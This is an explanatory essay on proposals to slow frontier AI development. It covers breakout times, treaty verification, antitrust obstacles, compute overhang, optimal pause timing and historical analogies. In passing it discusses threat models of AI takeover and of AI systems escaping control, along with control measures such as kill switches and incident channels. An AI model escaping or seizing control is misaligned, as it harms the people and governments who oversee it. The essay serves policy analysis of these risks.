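The ceiling matters more for AI than for uranium because a better model helps to build its successor, while a stock of enriched uranium doesn't help anyone enrich the next batch. Suppose developing a dangerous model takes ten equal stages, the seventh takes a year, and each later stage takes 20% less time than the one before. The last three stages would then take about two years, compared with three years at a constant pace.

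| Ceiling on permitted models | Stages left | Breakout time | Breakout time with half the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the way | 4 | about 35 months | about 71 months |
| 80% of the way | 2 | about 14 months | about 28 months |

Raising the ceiling from 60% to 80% halves the remaining distance but cuts the breakout time by about 61%. The last column assumes that halving the chips doubles the time, which is probably too simple, but it shows the trade-off the proposal relies on, in which governments could permit a stronger model if they also allowed each organisation fewer chips. Regulators would lower the ceiling if someone published a more efficient training method, and the chip limit if someone released a powerful model for anyone to download.

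The proposal's target is two to three years because the estimates are so uncertain. A planned three years might turn out to be one, which would still be long enough to act. But a planned one year might turn out to be four months, less time than American officials took to investigate the chip buyer Megaspeed, described earlier.

This approach relies on estimates of how far a model is from danger instead of a fixed compute threshold, but evaluators cannot yet make those estimates reliably. It might also require giving up existing models. The author, who believes full recursive self-improvement is only one to two years away, would destroy the weights of at least the strongest recent OpenAI and Anthropic models. Companies that earn billions from those models would resist, and a rival government would want proof that no copy survived.

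The Iran nuclear deal suggests that inspectors can verify compliance with agreed limits, but also that such a deal may not last. Inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the main limits. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran then exceeded those limits.

### What each side could check, and what it could hide

Both designs depend on what inspectors can see.

| Activity | What a rival could check | What a country could hide |
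|---|---|---|
| Making advanced chips | Factories, and sales of the machines they need | A small or outdated production line |
| Large data centres | Satellite images, power supply, inspections | Very little |
| Small clusters | Chip registers and sales records | Chips bought through a front company |
| Training in a declared data centre | Records of chip use, and repeats of part of the calculation | A banned run disguised as ordinary customer work |
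| Research on algorithms | Publications, interviews, whistleblowers | Most of what a small team does |
| Stored models | Declared copies | An undeclared copy |

Chip production is the easiest to watch, because ASML makes only about 60 of its most advanced chipmaking machines a year, at $200 million to $400 million each. Stored models are the hardest. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a drive the size of a matchbox, so no inspector could prove that a country had deleted its last copy.

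The draft treaty would be harder to enforce on small clusters. A thousand H100s could reach its limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 29 days, and a cluster that small would be too small for satellites to find. So inspectors would have to account for almost every chip, including those sold before the treaty began.

Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, proposes a verified agreement between the United States and China that 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* calls "Plan A". Data centres that train frontier models would publish their designs, training methods and alignment techniques, so that nobody gains an advantage from secret methods and hidden research does less damage. Data centres that serve customers would stay private. AI progress would continue at roughly its historical pace and reach superintelligence around 2040.

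Under Plan A, each country would also hold kill switches for the computing power the other had added since the deal began, and could destroy that computing power if the deal broke down. In the game above, this improves the outcome for a side that slows while its rival races, and worsens it for the rival, so each side would need less trust to begin. But both would have to accept a switch controlled by the other inside their most valuable infrastructure, with the dangers of misuse and attack described earlier. Publishing the methods would also help anyone outside the agreement who had enough chips.

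### The charge of a cartel

If the leading AI companies agreed among themselves to delay their next models, they might break the law. The US Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts treat a deal between competitors to limit output as one of the clearest violations. A good motive is not a defence. An engineers' society argued that it had to ban competitive bidding because cheap engineering endangers the public, but the Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978. AI companies could make almost the same argument for slowing down. Amodei accepts that some of the most useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support.

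The law allows several ways around the problem. Competitors may lobby together for a rule that binds them all, as the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" did. The government could also set a limit by statute, which would not be a private agreement. The Defense Production Act lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives those who follow them a defence against competition claims. Common safety tests carry less legal risk than a common delay because they do not directly limit what anyone can sell. The statute and the sponsored agreements would both require a government that wants a slowdown.

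Some critics argue that safety rules protect the companies that ask for them. In October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to get rules that would favour it. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objected to Amodei's second essay, saying that companies with armies of lawyers would write the rules and "close the club behind them". He also complained that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would control it.

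Whether a slowdown protects the leading companies depends on its design. Freezing every company at its present level preserves the leaders' lead while the freeze lasts, whereas setting one ceiling for everyone lets companies below it catch up, so the leaders lose most. Amodei's waiting period is closer to a ceiling, because it applies only to models that advance the frontier. It would still help the leaders if compliance were too expensive for any newcomer to join them. Le Pogam's complaint about officials is harder to answer after the Fable 5 order, and it is a reason to write the criteria for a stop into law.

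### Washington and Beijing

The Trump administration has favored voluntary commitments over regulation. On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. They promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions, and to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. NPR interpreted the accord as a sign that the government would not regulate for now. Trump has praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to CNBC.

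The accord probably helped evaluators gain access to OpenAI, which presented its November agreements as fulfilling it. But the accord's published steps cover checks, not the speed of development, and a company that ignored them would face no legal penalty. By early December, the accord had not led to a joint limit on development.

Competition with China is the most common reason given for refusing to slow down. Amodei estimates that the American lead is rarely more than six to 12 months. If every American company copied Anthropic's six-week delay, that would use up between an eighth and a quarter of a lead that size. The extra year or two that he wants would use up all of it, unless China slowed down too. He therefore supports tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against theft, and measures to stop rivals from training their models on American models' answers.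 Mowshowitz agrees that these measures would allow time for reasonable precautions.

Those measures slow China without its consent, which may make it less willing to agree to a joint slowdown. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75% and China's at 15%, so an agreement between the two would cover about nine-tenths of it. Unless both countries fear the next models more than they fear each other, China has little reason to sign a freeze that keeps it behind, and the United States has little reason to sign a ceiling that lets China catch up.

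The United States and China have begun talks, though on a smaller subject than slowing down AI. After President Xi's visit to Washington, Reuters reported in September that the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, which the American side calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The United States also announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The next exchange was due by November, but no result appears to have become public by early December. An incident channel would let one government warn the other that an AI system had escaped, without either having to reveal what it is building. Neither government appears to have offered to let the other's inspectors into its data centres.

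## What a slowdown gains and what it costs

Even if the United States and China agreed to slow AI development and could verify each other's compliance, the slowdown might achieve little. A delay lowers the risk only if people use the time well and the danger doesn't arrive all at once when the delay ends. Delay also has drawbacks, which some opponents think outweigh the benefits.

### What the time is for

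Supporters of a slowdown want time for security, safety research, lawmaking and public consent. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) estimates that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but he gives no calculation. The evidence that time lowers risk is better for some of these uses than for others.

A slowdown helps most with security, because engineers know how to do this work and can test the result. OpenAI used its 11-day pause in September to find and fix flaws in its training systems, though outside reviewers later found more. But a longer wait gives thieves more time. The blogger felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, warns that staying close to a dangerous capability without doing useful work could do net harm, because somebody may steal the model or build one as capable.

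The evidence on safety research is weaker. Amodei saw little to learn from the models of 2023 but calls today's "an almost endless gold mine of insight". Christiano calls the available fixes "promising but partial", and Mowshowitz criticizes Amodei for asserting without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Nobody has measured how much a year of alignment research reduces the chance of a catastrophe. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks getting the risk very low would take many years. Lifland does not expect a year or two to be enough, even if AI systems speed up the safety research (*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, 2026).

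Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares slow political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to greet another tree. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its main duties for high-risk AI systems will apply from December 2027, more than six years later. Two extra years would be too short to take a law from proposal to application at that pace, but they might be enough for a simpler law that legislators had already drafted.

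Public consent affects whether people have chosen the risk they face, though it would not make an AI system less likely to escape. A two-year delay from December 2026 would include an American presidential election, but it is unclear whether voters would use it to decide anything about AI.

The measures now on offer would gain less than a year. Lifland's group modelled Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help with AI research. On the generous assumption that the wait began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, it delayed the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if it stayed in force throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay these two milestones by about two and four weeks respectively. The company's six-week delay to pretraining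 would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect can be this small because the rest of the research continues. These estimates are medians of very wide ranges, from a group that wants a much longer slowdown.

### Overhang, with numbers

When one part of AI development is paused, the other parts can keep advancing. Chips improve, companies buy more of them, and researchers find better algorithms. This builds up unused capacity, called overhang, which a developer can use all at once when the pause ends.

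The effect of a slowdown is easier to measure in *effective compute*, which is the compute used in a training run multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. A run with five times the compute and algorithms three times as efficient has 15 times the effective compute. Suppose that compute for the largest runs grows fivefold a year, algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year, and governments stop large training runs.

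| What stops | For how long | Jump in effective compute at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs only | 6 months | about 4-fold |
| Large training runs only | 1 year | 15-fold |
| Large training runs only | 2 years | 225-fold |
| Large runs and growth in compute | 1 year | 3-fold |
| Large runs, growth in compute and half the progress in algorithms | 1 year | about 1.7-fold |

Without the one-year stop, the same fifteenfold growth would have come in smaller steps. A company that released a model every quarter would have roughly doubled its effective compute each time. After the stop, it could skip the first three models, and people would encounter the fourth without having learned from them.

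Both growth rates are close to published estimates. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year. The eight-month halving time for algorithms, mentioned earlier, amounts to a 2.8-fold improvement a year, with a plausible range of 1.8 to 5.3. Together, these figures imply a jump of about 7- to 26-fold after one year. These estimates cover years when people did most of the research. If AI systems have since doubled the pace at which algorithms improve, threefold a year becomes ninefold, and the jump becomes 45-fold.

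The example also assumes that companies keep buying chips they cannot use for large runs, put all of them into training as soon as the stop ends, and improve algorithms just as fast in the meantime. Felipecalerof gives reasons to doubt each assumption. Developers can test some new training methods only in very large runs. Chips are scarce, so many would be in use serving customers. If a slowdown lasted several years, weaker demand would also make chips improve more slowly. Fifteenfold is therefore nearer the top than the middle of the likely range after a one-year stop.

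In the simplest case, overhang only cancels the delay a pause gained, because models catch up to where they would have been without it. The pause does harm if this catching up happens just as models become dangerous. Gloor (2023), in *Why I'm in favor of immediate action in compute governance*, describes a further version of the worry. Training compute grows quickly at first because companies spend more each year. Once they reach the most they can spend, it grows mainly as chips get cheaper. Restraint now might postpone the fast growth in spending until models are more capable. Gloor still favored immediate action, as his title suggests.

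A government can shrink the jump by lifting a limit in stages. That would be harder with Buterin's soft pause, because the signatures turn on all the industrial chips at once, including any installed during the pause. The signing bodies could perhaps still do it by signing for one week in four at first, then every other week.

A large overhang is hardest to manage while the limit is still in force. As unused capacity grows, more companies and countries can afford to cross the limit, and they gain more by doing so. Felipecalerof thinks the overhang could eventually make a limit unenforceable, unless governments also restricted chip production and research, at a very high cost.

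### Stop now, slow steadily, or wait

Felipecalerof mainly argues that an hour of safety work is more useful at some levels of capability than at others. In a *critical window*, models are similar enough to the dangerous ones for researchers to learn from them, but cannot yet do the worst damage. A slowdown should therefore lengthen this window, and a delay before the window opens may add nothing.

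Suppose the window starts at 15 times the effective compute of today's best model and ends at 1,500 times. With no restraint, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, as above. The slowdown in the table limits training compute to doubling each year while algorithms still improve threefold, so effective compute grows sixfold a year.

| Policy | Enters the window | Leaves it | Time inside | Overhang on leaving |
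|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restraint | month 12 | month 32 | 20 months | none |
| Stop large runs for a year, now | month 12 | month 32 | 20 months | none |
| Freeze runs, compute and algorithms for a year, now | month 24 | month 44 | 20 months | none |
| Slow to sixfold a year, from now | month 18 | month 49 | 31 months | about 42-fold |
| Slow to sixfold a year, on entering the window | month 12 | month 43 | 31 months | about 10-fold |
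| Freeze everything for a year, on entering the window | month 12 | month 44 | 32 months | none |

Even a complete stop now adds no time inside the window. Slowing down at the right point adds 11 months and leaves a quarter as much overhang as slowing down from today. A complete freeze inside the window does slightly better, but it would have to include research on algorithms, and nobody knows how to enforce a ban on that.

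No clear signal marks the start of the window, so regulators could act late. In this example, a regulator who slowed development six months late would still get 28 months inside the window. If recursive self-improvement made effective compute grow a hundredfold in six months, the same delay would use up the entire window. Felipecalerof therefore prefers limits that regulators can tighten or loosen as evidence arrives. A full pause may still be right if danger appears suddenly or without warning, or if people need more time than any slowdown would provide.

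The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), wants to wait longest before pausing. He expects safety work to go fastest just after developers have built the system they need to make safe, because they can then test it and use it to help with the research. He suggests that this work would advance very rapidly for weeks or months, then more slowly but still fast for about a year, with diminishing returns after that. He advises reaching the capability quickly, then pausing before using it widely ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). He adds that if a pause comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse another when they need it.

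Christiano gives the best reason not to wait. He would slow down now so that developers and governments can prepare to brake hard later. He also thinks there is a material risk of an AI takeover within six to 12 months. If that is right, the window has already opened, and Bostrom's advice to hurry towards it is out of date. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also calls this period the "most treacherous stretch of the journey", though he wants to slow down and not stop. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious. If China refused a deal, he would resume as slowly as competition allowed.

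What a slowdown limits matters as much as when it happens. Felipecalerof cites an estimate that final training runs take only about a tenth of the compute that AI companies use for research and development. The estimate covers one company in one year, but if it is roughly right, a limit on training runs would leave most of the work on better algorithms untouched. Felipecalerof would cap each company's total research compute, tax use just below the cap, and limit single training runs as a backstop. A company could earn a higher cap by showing that it can manage faster progress safely. These measures would act more directly on algorithms, but companies could disguise research as customer service, and a cap that binds only the leaders helps their competitors catch up. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests another option, which is to limit the capability of models that companies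 use to automate AI research.

Amodei has also suggested checkpoints that a model may pass only with proof of alignment to match its capabilities, according to The Indian Express. Unlike a fixed delay, a checkpoint does not make safe models wait or let unsafe ones through when the time is up. But evaluators have to be able to tell safe models from unsafe ones. Lifland thinks the science of risk assessment is too weak for that, so he prefers limits on compute. Carlsmith expects restraint to work best as a series of decisions, with the standard applied again at each new level of capability. He warns against demanding something close to proof before anyone may proceed, because waiting also has risks.

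### The people who die in the meantime

Bostrom argues against delay. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and ageing, and he thinks a safe superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths. He compares building one to a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die.

His simplest calculation gives the average person 40 more years of life without superintelligence. With it, he assumes that everyone keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that building superintelligence kills everyone, building it raises life expectancy when

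(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

That compares building superintelligence now with never building it. To find the best delay, Bostrom lets safety work reduce the risk over time. If *p* is the risk today, *r* the rate at which it falls, *m* the present yearly death rate (1/40) and *n* the death rate afterwards (1/1,400), the best delay in years is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m* + *r*) / (*m* − *n*)],

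or zero if this comes out negative. The formula gives these results:

| Risk today | Risk falls by 5% of its value a year | By 20% a year | By 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | no delay | no delay | 7 months |
| 20% | no delay | 3.2 years | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 8.8 years | 7.3 years | 3.9 years |

The bottom row is striking because Christiano thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be about 50% if people built AI as fast as they could. A takeover might not kill everyone, but if it did, the optimal wait under Bostrom's formula would be longer than the one Amodei proposes. In Bostrom's more detailed models, which add discounting and a better quality of life, the optimal pause usually lasts months or a few years.

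The results also depend on a death rate that is too high for short delays. A constant rate of 1/40 means 2.5% of people, or 200 million, die each year. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or under 0.8%. Carlsmith uses 0.75%, and at that rate the best delay in the middle of the table rises from 3.2 years to 8.6. Using 0.75% somewhat overcorrects, because the people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age.

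Carlsmith's other objection is that Bostrom counts only people who are alive now. If future generations matter too, the main risk of waiting is that something else destroys civilisation first, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Carlsmith puts this risk at about 0.1% a year. On his figures, a further year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks research could easily achieve that for a few years, though perhaps not for decades. Bostrom leaves the interests of future people for later work and says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

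Delay harms some people more than others. Someone with a fatal illness loses more from a two-year wait than a healthy student does, and Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off favours going faster. Amodei feels the harm of delay personally because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. But not all older people want to hurry. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström finds the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI could kill him before he reaches 65.

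A slowdown at the frontier also leaves existing models in use. Hospitals and laboratories could keep adopting them, so the medical loss is what the next models would have added beyond what people can still achieve with the present ones. The same applies to economic growth. If companies have barely begun to use the AI they can already buy, they would lose much less from a year without better models than from a year without AI.

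### A lead for the careless, and a brake in someone's hands

A slowdown that binds only careful developers lets the others get ahead. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* cites the writer Scott Alexander's version of this objection, that safety campaigners would mainly slow the United States while people elsewhere moved quickly. Bostrom adds that a pause with an exemption for national security could move the work into military programmes, which are more secretive and more focused on destructive uses.

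Neither government welcomed Amodei's call in September. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins", while China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly.

One reply is that a leading developer can slow down without being overtaken. A company six months ahead could use five months for safety work and still finish first. Bostrom finds this sort of pause relatively attractive because it needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. But he notes that it is unclear who is ahead, and that any lead is only a few months. Rivals would have to slow down together to gain years.

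Joint restraint has a different drawback, which worries Carlsmith most: it concentrates power in whoever decides when AI development stops and resumes. Bostrom fears that the enforcement system could push the world towards totalitarianism, and that a short pause could become a permanent ban if officials postponed the restart each time it came due.

A law can guard against endless postponement by making the limits expire unless legislators renew them, but developers would then have a reason to stockpile chips and wait. A schedule that loosens the limits in small steps would reduce both problems, because the limits would not all lift at once. The concentration of power is harder to fix, but an unrestrained race could also leave one company or government with far too much power if AI turns out to be as powerful as its developers expect.

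### If AI is a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor, who forecast slow economic change, object to drastic intervention for a different reason. They expect AI to cause the kinds of harm that earlier technologies caused, such as inequality, and think measures designed for uncontrollable superintelligence could make these harms much worse. If governments allowed only a few companies to build powerful AI, those companies would face less competition, and everyone would depend on the same few systems, so one fault could do damage everywhere. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead work on resilience, the ability to withstand failures and recover from them, and on reducing uncertainty about where AI is heading.

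They also think that AI adoption is already slow in dangerous fields. They found that systems that predict crime, insurance risk or child abuse mostly use statistical methods that are decades old, partly because newer ones are harder to check. A widely used tool for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Failures like this make institutions cautious even without an order to slow down.

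This argument is good for hospitals and courts but weaker for AI companies. The main reason to slow frontier AI development is recursive self-improvement, and the companies that build AI have been quick to use it themselves. Anthropic says Claude already writes nearly all of the company's code. If the important changes happen inside a few laboratories, caution in hospitals and courts will not slow them.

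If they are right that adoption takes decades, the public would lose little from a year without new frontier models, because most organisations would still be learning to use the old ones. The harm would come from the rules and institutions set up around the pause, especially licences that shut out newcomers. That is a reason to begin with measures that are useful whoever is right, such as reporting incidents, testing models and securing them against theft, and to require strong evidence before setting up anything that is hard to dismantle.

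### A moratorium that held and a treaty that didn't

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They worried about bacteria that might resist antibiotics or carry genes from tumour viruses. Researchers around the world appear to have complied, including signatories who had wanted to do such experiments themselves. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to let most of the work resume, with stricter laboratory precautions for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines the following year.

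The moratorium lasted about seven months and covered only a few kinds of experiment. The scientists used the time to sort experiments by risk and plan precautions, including weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. Later work suggested that the dangers were smaller than they had feared, and regulators relaxed the rules. The delay cannot have held the field back much, since by 1982 American doctors could prescribe human insulin made by bacteria. But because the later work pointed to smaller dangers, nobody can show that the moratorium prevented a disaster.

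It also had advantages that AI lacks. The field was small, most of its members relied on public grants that they could lose, and hardly any companies were waiting to sell the results. There was also little overhang, because the researchers had stopped the experiments through which the field advanced.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began to sign in 1972, banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug enterprise. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme only in 1992.

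The treaty had some value, since most of its members seem to have kept to it. But the Soviet Union, one of the two strongest powers, broke it on a huge scale for nearly two decades, and suspicion alone was not enough to make it stop. Cheating on an AI agreement could be easier to detect if it involved large data centres, which are harder to disguise than a drug factory, but not if it involved research into algorithms. The temptation to cheat might also be greater. The Soviet Union could hardly have used its germs without risking nuclear war, whereas a country that secretly kept improving its AI could use the results every day in its laboratories, companies and armed forces.
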